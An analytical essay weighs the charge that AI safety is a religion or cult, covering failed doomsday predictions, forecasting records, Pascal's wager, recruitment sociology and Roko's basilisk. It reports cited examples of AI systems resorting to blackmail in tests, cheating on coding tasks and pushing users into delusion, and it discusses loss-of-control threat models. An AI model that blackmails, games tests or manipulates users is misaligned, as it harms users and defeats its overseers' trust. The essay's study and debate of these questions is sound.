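In *The AI messiah*, the social scientist Ryan Briggs (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to imagine a man who tells them that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people have prepared, he says, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If they haven't, everyone will die, or worse. Briggs argued that most arguments for investing heavily in alignment have the same form. He gave such arguments almost no weight, because people have made many of them and all have been wrong so far.

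The strongest form of this argument is advice for outsiders, and it doesn't depend on anyone in AI safety being secretly religious. Most people cannot check the technical case for extinction, and they know that a clever speaker can make a false conclusion sound convincing. They can, however, look at how similar claims have turned out. Apocalyptic predictions have a very poor record and the AI warning resembles them, so it deserves less belief than its arguments alone would justify. Asking experts inside the movement doesn't help much, since a survey of leading believers would have supported many earlier prophecies too. Briggs himself told commenters that he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of thinking AI might be very dangerous.

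### The record of failed predictions

Secular writers have also predicted disasters that never came. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared his warning with three older predictions. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. President Carter warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. The editorial also quotes Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years.

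Ehrlich was badly wrong, but Carter and Thunberg are weaker examples. Carter was describing what would happen if oil demand kept growing as fast as it had been, and proven reserves grow when companies look for more oil. The Thunberg sentence sets a deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for extinction, so the passing of five years cannot refute it, although most climate scientists do not expect extinction. The editorial board also chose only failures. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, has a similar list of panics that supposedly all proved wrong. The list includes a pundit's 2019 warning about the next pandemic, which began that December, although the pundit may have had the death toll wrong.

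A fair list of past doomsday warnings would include those that scientists got right. In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering common objections to AI risk, Will Petillo points out that most doomsday claims in history rested on religious belief and that only a small minority had the support of many relevant experts. That minority includes chemists' warnings in the 1970s that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases would damage the ozone layer. Governments restricted the gases and the worst of the damage never happened, so a careless list-maker could count the warnings as a false alarm.

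The track record of apocalyptic warnings also depends on which warnings are counted. In reply to Briggs, commenters described a physicist who warns in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming and an Aztec scout who reports in 1519 that strangers have landed on the coast. An Aztec ruler who dismissed the scout because priests were always predicting disaster would have been reasoning much as Briggs did. Briggs replied that he meant only warnings that a godlike creature is coming and that people's preparations will decide between paradise and death. Those warnings do have a terrible record. But a critic who narrows the class enough to exclude the bomb and the Spanish has already made most of the judgment by grouping AI with gods rather than with weapons or invasions.

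Another answer, which appeared on the same forum, relies on survivorship. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record will show only failures, however dangerous the world is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of bias an anthropic shadow. Statisticians and philosophers dispute how much it should change estimates of the risk, but it explains little of the record of failed predictions. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have reported that he was right. And humanity can die out only once, so even if it did, nearly everyone who had named an earlier date would have been wrong.

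### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the penalty that a warning should pay for its apocalyptic form:

P(true | form) = P(form | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(form | true) × P(true) + P(form | false) × P(false)]

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. Suppose someone gives a warning a 5% chance of being true before noticing its apocalyptic form. Suppose also that 80% of false alarms and 60% of true warnings take that form. The top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the bottom is 0.03 + (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.79. The chance that the warning is true falls from 5% to about 3.8%, which would hardly change anyone's plans.

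If only 20% of true warnings take apocalyptic form, the chance falls to about 1.3%. How far it falls depends on how much more often false alarms take this form than true warnings do. The table keeps the share of false alarms that take this form at 80% and adds a second person who starts from a 50% chance.

| Share of true warnings in apocalyptic form | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
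| 20% | 1.3% | 20% |
| 60% | 3.8% | 43% |
| 80% | 5% | 50% |
| 100% | 6.2% | 56% |

In the bottom row, the resemblance makes the warning more believable, because someone who has correctly foreseen the end of humanity can hardly avoid sounding apocalyptic. If "apocalyptic form" just means predicting the end of humanity, then every extinction warning has it, true or false, so it isn't evidence either way. The argument from resemblance therefore has to be about optional features, such as a promised paradise, a date within the listener's lifetime, or a small group who alone understand what is coming. AI warnings vary a lot in how many of these they have.

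Nobody has measured whether apocalyptic features are more common in false warnings than in true ones. A researcher could collect old warnings and have readers who didn't know the outcomes score them for these features. No extinction warning has come true, so the researcher would have to use lesser disasters and hope that the pattern carries over. Heeded warnings, such as the one about the ozone layer, would need careful sorting because action may have prevented the harm they predicted. Until someone does this study, any claim that the resemblance is damning or trivial is a guess.

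It is also easy to count the record of failed prophecies twice. Someone who arrived at 5% by considering that record has already lowered their estimate because the AI warning resembles those prophecies, and shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. The result is also only a starting point. If a person at 1.3% then found evidence that was ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't, their estimate would rise to almost 12%. So even on assumptions that favor Briggs, the resemblance is a reason to ask for more evidence, and I don't see how it could be a reason to ignore that evidence.

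### Where an idea comes from

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of its origin. Georges Lemaître, who proposed around 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected the faint radiation that such a beginning should have left behind, and Hoyle's complaint about the resemblance proved irrelevant.

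Still, the origin of a belief can be relevant. If people would have come to believe in an AI apocalypse whatever the facts about AI, because their culture already told similar stories, then their belief is poor evidence for it. Geraci's claim that hopes of uploading minds descend from Jewish and Christian apocalypses would matter in this way if he could establish it. But it would undermine only the testimony of believers. The strength of an argument about how training shapes a system's goals doesn't depend on who thought of it.

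The historian Thomas Moynihan argues in *X-Risk* that existential risk is a modern idea, not a secular repeat of religious prophecy. People have always told stories about the end of the world, but Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* argues that ancient mythologies lacked the idea of a physical universe that carries on after humans have gone. That idea appeared in the eighteenth century, once people had begun to see themselves as one vulnerable biological species in a universe that guaranteed them nothing. In Moynihan's phrase, apocalypse gives "a sense of an ending", while extinction is "the ending of sense". A Last Judgment settles accounts and shows that history had a point, whereas extinction leaves nobody for whom anything could have a point.

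The distinction seriously weakens the argument from resemblance. If Daniel and the Church Universal and Triumphant were not predicting extinction, their failures are little evidence against people who are, and the relevant record shrinks to a few centuries of mostly secular warnings. That record still includes the mistaken warnings of Ehrlich and his contemporaries.

Some people in AI safety also imagine a hopeful ending. The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI able to match an AI company's researchers in 2027. In the group's preferred plan, developers slow down and build superintelligence only around 2040, when they trust their alignment methods. People then hold an "End Of The World Party" with champagne and fall asleep dreaming of an "ineffable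 future". A third plan, in which nobody builds superintelligence and life goes on much as before, gets a few short paragraphs. Moynihan's distinction defends a plain warning of extinction against the comparison with religion, but it doesn't defend the hopeful ending in the group's preferred plan.

### What the forecasters got right

AI warnings include claims that people can check well before any predicted catastrophe, whereas many prophecies can't be checked until the appointed day. Most notably, the warnings include claims about what AI systems will be able to do by a given year. People who took these claims about AI seriously have lately predicted its progress rather well.

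In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a charity that steers people toward careers in AI safety, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

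Todd chose which forecasts to score and has long argued that AI would advance quickly, but most of his examples are scored against outside benchmarks. Older comparisons show less underestimation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters were close on most measures but underestimated progress in cybersecurity by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an earlier survey, in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded six years after the survey that they had been "just right". Underestimating AI progress may therefore be a fairly recent habit. None of these comparisons looks like the record of a movement whose predictions keep failing.

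Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that successful AI forecasts deserve much credit. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he places AI forecasts in the same tradition as Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer simulation to predict overshoot and collapse. In his view, charts and exponential curves make old anxieties look objective. He thinks AI forecasts come true because they are "design documents" that describe what companies with trillions of dollars already intend to build.

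This argument has some merit, but it weakens the comparison with Ehrlich. Several very rich companies are trying to build superintelligence, whereas no company in the 1970s was trying to cause a famine. If a forecast is really a plan, and the plan is roughly on schedule, that is a good reason to expect it to come true. Recht seems to agree, since he ends by saying that people should be scared of what the technologists want. *The Limits to Growth* is also a poor example of a failed forecast, because its standard scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century.

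The larger difficulty is that nobody in Todd's comparison was forecasting extinction. His items are test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work. The route from capable AI to extinction by loss of control has further steps, which one can write as a product:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(loss of control | superintelligence) × P(extinction | loss of control)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these are 50%, 20% and 50%, which gives 5%. A skeptic who now thinks superintelligence 90% likely, having seen how forecasters underestimated AI, should move to 9%. Even certainty that it is coming would give only 10%, because the test scores are almost no evidence about the other two factors, except perhaps that faster progress leaves safety researchers less time. Someone who forecast FrontierMath scores correctly can still be wrong about whether engineers will keep control. Despite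 the rapid gains on tests, there has been no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected.

Extinction forecasts also have weaknesses of their own. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, in which experts consistently overestimated dangers from their own field and forecasts became much less accurate the further ahead they looked. On this view, forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy because their accuracy is so hard to estimate. There is also no base rate for human extinction that could be used to correct them. The objection about distance has weakened somewhat as the predicted dates have come closer, but the objection about experts still applies because some of the most alarming estimates come from people who work on alignment.

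### A worldview that evidence can hardly touch

The complaint that a theory never risks failing is harder to answer than a failed prediction. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel made this complaint in her 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. She titled the review *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Soares told her his own figure was above 95%. Soares also objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk".

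Samuel compared the dispute to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. She found the book's case compelling until she read people who think AI is a normal technology. Then she found theirs compelling, but she could not hold both in mind at once. She uses "worldview" to mean a connected set of assumptions, values and methods for interpreting evidence. Believers therefore interpret new evidence through their worldview, so it seldom changes their assumptions. Her account applies to the optimists too, although her title doesn't indicate this.

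Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "more theology than science". The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the dispute. They distinguish theological beliefs from merely false ones, such as belief in a flat earth. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about an all-powerful being that does not exist, explain it through parables, and make no predictions about present systems that could prove them wrong. Dario Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, has also criticized arguments that derive doom from first principles.

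Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence. Their theory is that training gives AI systems alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behavior in existing systems that they think fit this theory, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They also argue that friendly chatbots shouldn't reassure anyone. Companies trained these chatbots repeatedly until they said friendly things, so their friendliness is little evidence of what they would do with more power. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers must get alignment right while a system is still too weak to resist, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

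Barnett and colleagues reply that the listed behavior is thoroughly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They compare distrusting a friendly chatbot to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Neither reply seems decisive to me. Models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will look human to someone, and a theory of "human drives" is as hard to disprove as one of alien drives. A better comparison for the chatbot is a job applicant whose coach has rehearsed every answer with him until he sounds generous. He may well be generous, but the interview is weak evidence of it.

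Their more practical point is stronger. Developers have made language models much easier to control by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, and Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue through many intermediate levels of power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it will stop working at some point because of the gap between a system that can't defeat humanity and one that can. They could be right, but nobody can fully test the claim without building the dangerous system. People should be less confident in claims that are hard to test, and 99.5% is very confident. The same caution applies to anyone who is sure that the gap doesn't exist.

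How far evidence could settle the matter depends on what the two sides disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. It found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones on existential risk. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts and mostly did not disagree about values. They differed over forecasts and over what causes what, such as how fast capabilities will grow and whether people can recover from a failure. This counts somewhat against Samuel's picture of two sides living in different worlds, since they share their facts and most of their values. But forecasts and causal claims about machines that don't exist yet are hard to test against today's facts. The paper mentions an earlier project in which opposing experts worked through their differences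 for months and still converged very little.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should bet on belief, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Critics say that AI safety reasons the same way, multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. Such reasoning is unreliable because it can be used to justify any conclusion. Anyone can invent a disaster with a one-in-a-trillion chance and a death toll large enough to justify a remedy, or an opposite disaster that the remedy would cause, to justify rejecting it.

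Some arguments for working on existential risk are open to this objection. Bostrom argued in 2013 that the future could contain so many people that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a hundred million lives. Readers have good reason to be suspicious of that argument.

But the people whose warnings made news in 2026 gave substantial probabilities. Philip Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Hinton called this "not unreasonable" on the BBC. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted by Wennerberg, gave perhaps a 20% chance of a broader outcome, in which misaligned AI disrupts ordinary life within a year through death, enslavement or the surrounding damage. A 10% chance of killing eight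 billion people is an expected 800 million deaths, not counting future generations. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. Even the 1.3% left by the harsher of the two illustrative calculations means about a hundred million expected deaths, so the resemblance to religion cannot by itself reduce the danger to the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments.

Critics can still say that the high estimates are wrong. Ball complains that journalists have hardly asked where the estimates come from and assume that the people who make the technology know best. This is fair, because building a language model doesn't train anyone to estimate the odds of extinction. But it is an ordinary dispute about evidence, and the comparison with Pascal adds nothing to it.

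Pascal's wager does return in a smaller form when a single donor or researcher decides what to do, because someone can believe that the risk is 10% and still have almost no chance of changing it. A single voter or a blood donor in a large hospital system is also unlikely to change the overall outcome, but most of these people don't think a Pascalian argument has misled them. They can usually explain how many small contributions add up. A donor to AI safety likewise needs to be able to explain what the money pays for and how that would make a dangerous system easier to control.

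## How the imagery affected recruitment

A newcomer to AI safety soon hears that the work might help save the world. Sociologists have studied how people respond to such appeals. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes how people joined a small religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the earth to the Garden of Eden by 1967.

### Friends before doctrine

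Lofland and Stark studied the American branch of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders call Moonies, but disguised its name. They observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and had complete information on 15 of its 21 converts.

They concluded that conversion depended on seven conditions. Before meeting the group, a convert had long felt acutely frustrated, tended to see problems in religious terms, and had found conventional religion inadequate and searched for something better, either in one church after another or in occult groups. The convert then met the group at a turning point, such as a failed business or the end of college, and grew fond of at least one member. Friends and family outside the group were absent or had little influence. The last condition was intensive daily contact with members, which turned people who only professed belief into people who worked for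 the cause.

Converts typically became attached to the group's members while they still doubted its teachings. Lofland and Stark describe final conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The group's first missionary in America befriended a housewife they call Bertha. Two of Bertha's neighbors followed her into the group, then the husband of one of them, and then his workmate.

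Later researchers kept the Lofland-Stark model's emphasis on social ties but discarded much of the rest. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies and found that only bonds with members and intensive interaction seemed indispensable. Frustration explained little, partly because people who never convert are often frustrated too. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, studied a Buddhist movement and thought that only intensive interaction was essential. Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that Lofland said he had never meant the model for wider use.

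Everton says in *Networks and Religion* that recruitment through personal ties is about as close to a law as the social sciences get, although there are exceptions, possibly including China's illegal house churches. Most social movements, not just religious ones, recruit this way, and people often find jobs through acquaintances. If AI safety recruits through friends, it resembles a political campaign or an employer as much as a church.

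Converts' explanations of their own conversion need careful handling, because conversion changes how they see their past. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon asks how a sociologist can then use their stories to explain the conversion. Greil and Rudy trust converts' memories of events, such as moving to a new city, more than their memories of feelings. The same caution applies when people explain why they joined or left AI safety.

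### From a fan fiction to a job

Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, told The New York Times for *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) that she started reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* when she was 14. Her path is fairly typical. Yudkowsky's 660,000-word novel hardly mentions AI. Harry wants to abolish death, but this world-saving ambition is part of a story about a clever boy who investigates magic scientifically. Other people start with 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that Benjamin Todd co-founded, which ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems. It also talks about enormous stakes, but in the language of career planning.

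The next step is usually a forum or a local group, which offers friends and people to argue with. At Lighthaven, a Berkeley complex run by the company behind LessWrong, people meet every Tuesday evening to discuss Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Joseph said the community "attracts outsiders", and gave the example of a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion and finds acceptance among readers of the novel. Effective altruists may also pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income until they retire, which resembles a tithe, although the only promised result is "a significant amount of good".

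Joseph then won a place in MATS, a 2024 summer fellowship at Lighthaven that she considers a more important way into AI safety than academia. Researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose the fellows, so a place can lead to a job. She remembered the stained glass, the stone cherubs and a locked door with a sign reading "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office". "All of this feels mythic," she said, adding that even scientists who aren't rationalists find it compelling, as people once did the Manhattan Project. Her account is good testimony that grand stakes attract technical people, but the Manhattan Project was a weapons program that could attract physicists without any religious imagery.

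The final step in recruitment is a job, with a salary, colleagues and interesting problems. By then, talk of extinction is part of ordinary social life. In the Religion News Service article *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".

The imagery is most openly religious among people who have already joined the community. In 2011 Raymond Arnold, a web developer who grew up between Catholicism and atheism, invited nineteen friends to a New York apartment to try a winter solstice ceremony for rationalists. Nearly five hundred people attended the Berkeley version in December 2025, where a 28-person choir sang and the chandeliers went dark one by one. At the darkest point Arnold told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*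 (Duncan, 2026), a hostile but detailed essay, reports that Arnold has described his role as that of a "village priest". Such a ceremony may help keep people in the community, but few people are likely to have found AI safety through it.

### What the surveys show

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey has the best recent numbers on how people enter the movement. Respondents most often first heard about it through personal contacts (17.9%), 80,000 Hours (15.8%), and books, articles or blog posts (12.7%). They could also select any number of things that had helped them get involved. The table shows four of these for highly engaged and less engaged respondents. Astral Codex Ten is Scott Alexander's blog.

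| Source | First heard there | Helped them get involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45.0% | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | 30.6% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 25.4% | 20.6% | 31.0% |

People who knew other effective altruists were much more likely to be deeply involved, while readers of the blog were more likely to stay only loosely involved. This is roughly what research on conversion would predict. But the survey can't establish which came first, because anyone who becomes deeply involved will meet more effective altruists. It also somewhat overstates the role of 80,000 Hours, which sent many of its own followers to the survey. Without those respondents, the share who said the charity had helped them falls from 59.2% to 53.2%.

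Effective altruists also work on global poverty and animal welfare, so many of these people never entered AI safety. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that engagement was the strongest predictor of which causes respondents favored, and that more engaged respondents rated AI risk higher. Perhaps newcomers gradually accept their friends' opinions about AI, as the Moonies accepted their friends' opinions about God, or perhaps people who already worry about AI have more reason to get involved. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a survey that follows the same people from their first meeting.

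LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's followers discussed the end of the world, has become a much less important route into effective altruism. In 2014, 39.1% of survey respondents had first heard of the movement there, but by 2024 the share was below 10%. A charity focused on careers has taken its place. LessWrong's more apocalyptic writing therefore probably did not directly attract most recent recruits, although some of its ideas reached them through other channels.

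LessWrong's users more often found the forum through reading than through friends. In its 2024 survey, 21.9% said they had found it through the Harry Potter novel, 17.3% through Alexander's blog, and 12.7% through a friend. The survey had 279 respondents, down from 3,083 in 2016. LessWrong began a newer survey in December 2025, but its index, *Surveys*, lists no results from it.

In the LessWrong survey, 91.6% of respondents were male at birth. Among effective altruists, 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women. About a quarter of the women had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, compared with 15% of the men. Women were less likely to have found it through LessWrong or Alexander's blog. Apocalyptic language is not necessarily the cause of the shortage of women, since 58% of LessWrong's respondents worked in or studied computing, which is mostly male anyway.

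About 78% of respondents to a LessWrong survey called themselves atheists, and 9% were theists of any strength. Yet about 63% had grown up in families that were at least lukewarmly theist. The survey has no comparison group of atheist programmers who never joined, many of whom must also have religious parents, so it cannot show whether the community attracts people who lost one faith and were looking for another. The 2024 survey of effective altruists did not ask about religion.

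Alignment researchers have received less attention. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 375 people from this group and the wider effective altruism community about their demographics, personality and views on alignment. The survey can describe who is in the field, but showing what attracted them would require earlier data on the same people.

### Hope at a conference, despair on a forum

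The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the emotions behind this kind of talk. She read LessWrong without posting, and in March 2016 she took part in discussions at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the conference. Its Facebook group had 681 members, but 50 to 60 people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy or technical subjects. Singler counted four men for every woman on the first day.

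Singler used the conference as her example of hope. One speaker, whom she calls E, said there was "a strong ethical imperative" to eliminate unpleasant experiences, and proposed using technology to make people happier from birth. E also told the young academics in the audience to do more than write journal articles. Others expected humans to change their bodies and leave the earth. When Singler suggested to the society that its search for an ultimate basis for goodness sounded like talk about God, its members strongly denied it.

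Her example of despair was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about an AI that punishes people, which a LessWrong user posted in 2010. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. Some users noticed the religious parallels. A few said the basilisk resembled the God they had learned about in Sunday school, who punishes sin, and others compared it to Pascal's wager.

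Singler found anxiety behind both the optimistic and the pessimistic predictions. The transhumanists' hopes began with distress about present suffering, and their predictions, like those on LessWrong, came with demands for action. This helps explain why someone might go from wanting to build superintelligence to wanting to prevent it, as Yudkowsky did, and keep much the same sense of mission.

Her evidence is much less informative about recruitment, because she watched people who had already come to the conference or the forum. The basilisk is also an extreme case from a site that mostly discusses other things. Critics accused its promoters of using fear to raise money for AI research, but the ban on discussing it counts against that. The apocalyptic idea frightened some members, but the episode isn't evidence that anyone joined because of it.

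### A religion-shaped hole

Émile Torres, a philosopher, grew up in an evangelical family, left the faith, and then took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s Torres wrote about AI and the future of civilization alongside some of the movement's best-known figures. Torres now calls themself an "ardent apostate" and is one of the movement's fiercest critics, having helped coin the label TESCREAL for transhumanism and related ideologies.

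Torres sees close parallels between the promises of transhumanism and those of Christianity: immortality, a paradise without suffering, and even resurrection, for people who have their bodies frozen. Torres is the clearest case here of someone for whom the imagery of salvation itself seems to have mattered. They now oppose the movement and argue that it is a secular religion, which is not grounds for dismissing their account but does give them a reason to remember joining as a religious act. It is more certain that Torres left one worldview and adopted another than that the imagery was the motive, since many people who leave a church take up politics or running instead.

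Joseph, by contrast, talks about acceptance, a good training program and work that feels important, and she does not describe losing a faith. She is not a pure example of a secular recruit, though, because she uses the word "mythic". Geoffrey Hinton is perhaps closer to one, since he joined the public warnings about AI in 2023 after decades of building neural networks, without first going through a forum or a fellowship.

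These cases also show that recruits were looking for different things. At the same meeting, Torres might find a replacement for heaven, Joseph might find colleagues, and a third person might find a job lead.

### Who stayed away

Established academics are the best-documented group that kept its distance from AI safety. Saphra's comparison with religious recruiters suggests that the field's manner put them off. The New York Times offers similar evidence, reporting that many technology leaders who share rationalist ideas avoid the name because it has attracted ridicule. Still, an academic in 2014 had ordinary reasons to stay away, including few jobs, little peer-reviewed work and a danger that seemed remote. Many more academics work on AI safety now that there are jobs and capable systems to study, although people still compare the field to a religion.

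Only 4% of respondents on LessWrong called themselves committed theists. The forum's founder is an outspoken atheist, and the hero of its favorite novel refuses to take anything on faith. A devout Christian might well leave for those reasons before hearing about superintelligence. Some religious observers do recognize religious forms among the rationalists. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told the Times that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of it applied to them.

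Researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, object to the ideas behind AI safety as well as its religious vocabulary. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that attitudes inherited from eugenics run through the whole group of futurist movements. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, complains that such movements get people to neglect problems "in the here and now" for a fantastical future. Anyone who agrees with these objections would stay away from AI safety even if no one in it used religious language. That language may have made the split more bitter, but the two sides also disagree about where attention and money should go.

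### Warnings that recruited builders

Yudkowsky's writing also attracted people who went on to build the technology he feared. According to RNS, Sam Altman has credited him with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who helped finance the company. Google bought it less than four years later for $650 million. Many of the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had ties to effective altruism and thought OpenAI was too careless.

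For AI safety, the most important effect on recruitment may be that warnings about AI also attract people to building it. A warning that AI could end the world implies that it could be the most powerful technology ever made, and some ambitious people will decide that they had better build it first, or more carefully than the next company. A sober technical paper with the same conclusion would have this effect without any religious imagery, though it would reach fewer readers than popular fiction.

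### Imagery, argument and money

Timing helps a little in separating the pull of money from that of the ideas, the mission and the community. When the Singularity Institute began in 2000, the field had hardly any money and few jobs, so the institute's early followers must have come mostly for the other reasons. Rationalists and effective altruists have since put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks. Salaries and fellowships can explain much of the later growth, because people cannot work full-time on a problem if nobody will pay them. But ChatGPT arrived during the same period and made the arguments more believable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of money.

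Money clearly doesn't fully explain the choices of people who give it up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. He had spent three years making AI models more capable, so he is not an example of recruitment into safety work. Giving up the shares is evidence that he believed the warning, but it doesn't show whether an argument or an image convinced him.

The effect of the imagery is harder to separate from that of the argument, because the claim that AI could kill everyone makes the work sound momentous in any wording. Joseph might have found a fellowship just as "mythic" if its organizers had never used religious language. The surveys cannot separate the two effects because they record which website or friend brought someone in, but not what that person read or heard.

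A fellowship program could test fairly cheaply whether apocalyptic imagery affects who applies, by randomly sending plain or apocalyptic invitations and comparing the applicants. It could also ask all applicants for their reasons before admitting anyone, and ask them all again a year later. If the reasons given by successful applicants had become more alike while those given by rejected applicants had not, the community would have taught its new members how to explain why they came.

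## The accusation that AI safety is a cult

Critics of AI safety often call it a cult. Some mean the whole field and others mean the rationalist community, but much of their evidence comes from a few small groups at the community's edges, one of which police have linked to six deaths. Joining through friends and finding a mission in the cause are not enough to identify a cult, since people also join charities and political campaigns this way.

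### From technical term to insult

In the early twentieth century the German theologian Ernst Troeltsch distinguished churches, which take in almost everyone and accept the society around them, from sects, whose members choose to join and live by stricter rules. He used the term mysticism for the search for private religious experience with little organization, and later sociologists developed this idea into the "cult". According to Athabasca University's online dictionary entry *CULT*, sociologists came to see sects as groups that split from established religions to protect an older orthodoxy, and cults as groups that began outside a society's norms and might grow into new religions.

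Cults in this sense were usually small, informal and short-lived, and many had no commanding leader. Early LessWrong, an open forum where people with unusual ideas argued, would have come fairly close to the definition if its users had been religious.

The popular meaning of "cult" is nearly the opposite of the technical one. In the 1970s parents and journalists used the word for new religions such as the Unification Church. After more than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple's settlement in Guyana, the word came to suggest a tyrant and his obedient followers. The sociologist James Richardson traced this change from Troeltsch onward in *Definitions of Cult* (1993). Some colleagues had tried to save the word by combining its technical and popular meanings, which he thought was futile. He recommended that scholars stop using it and that courts exclude it from legal proceedings.

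Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion who has written extensively about Jonestown, agrees that the word "cult" mostly expresses disapproval. In *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018), an article for the website Erraticus, she prefers to say that an institution shows "cult-like behavior", which can be true of a fraternity or a sales team. She would presume a group innocent until a court convicts its leaders, and then call it criminal.

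Moore also explains why experts on these groups disagree so much. Psychologists and counselors mostly meet people whom a group has harmed, while sociologists and historians study whole memberships. She compares this to asking people about marriage, where someone just out of a messy divorce will answer differently from someone happily married. Writing about rationalists has the same problem, since former members of the worst groups have the most to tell a journalist.

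### Roko's basilisk

The strangest episode that critics cite is Roko's basilisk, the thought experiment that frightened some LessWrong users in 2010. A user called Roko posted it that July. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible.
2. Every day of delay costs lives that it could have saved, so it would want people in the past to have built it sooner.
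3. If people in the past expected it to punish anyone who knew about it and didn't do everything possible to help, some of them would help out of fear.
4. It therefore has a reason to carry out the punishment, if necessary on a perfect simulation of someone who has died.

The AI would have no reason to punish people who had never heard the argument, because they couldn't have responded to the threat. Reading the post was therefore supposed to put the reader in danger, so people named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature whose glance kills.

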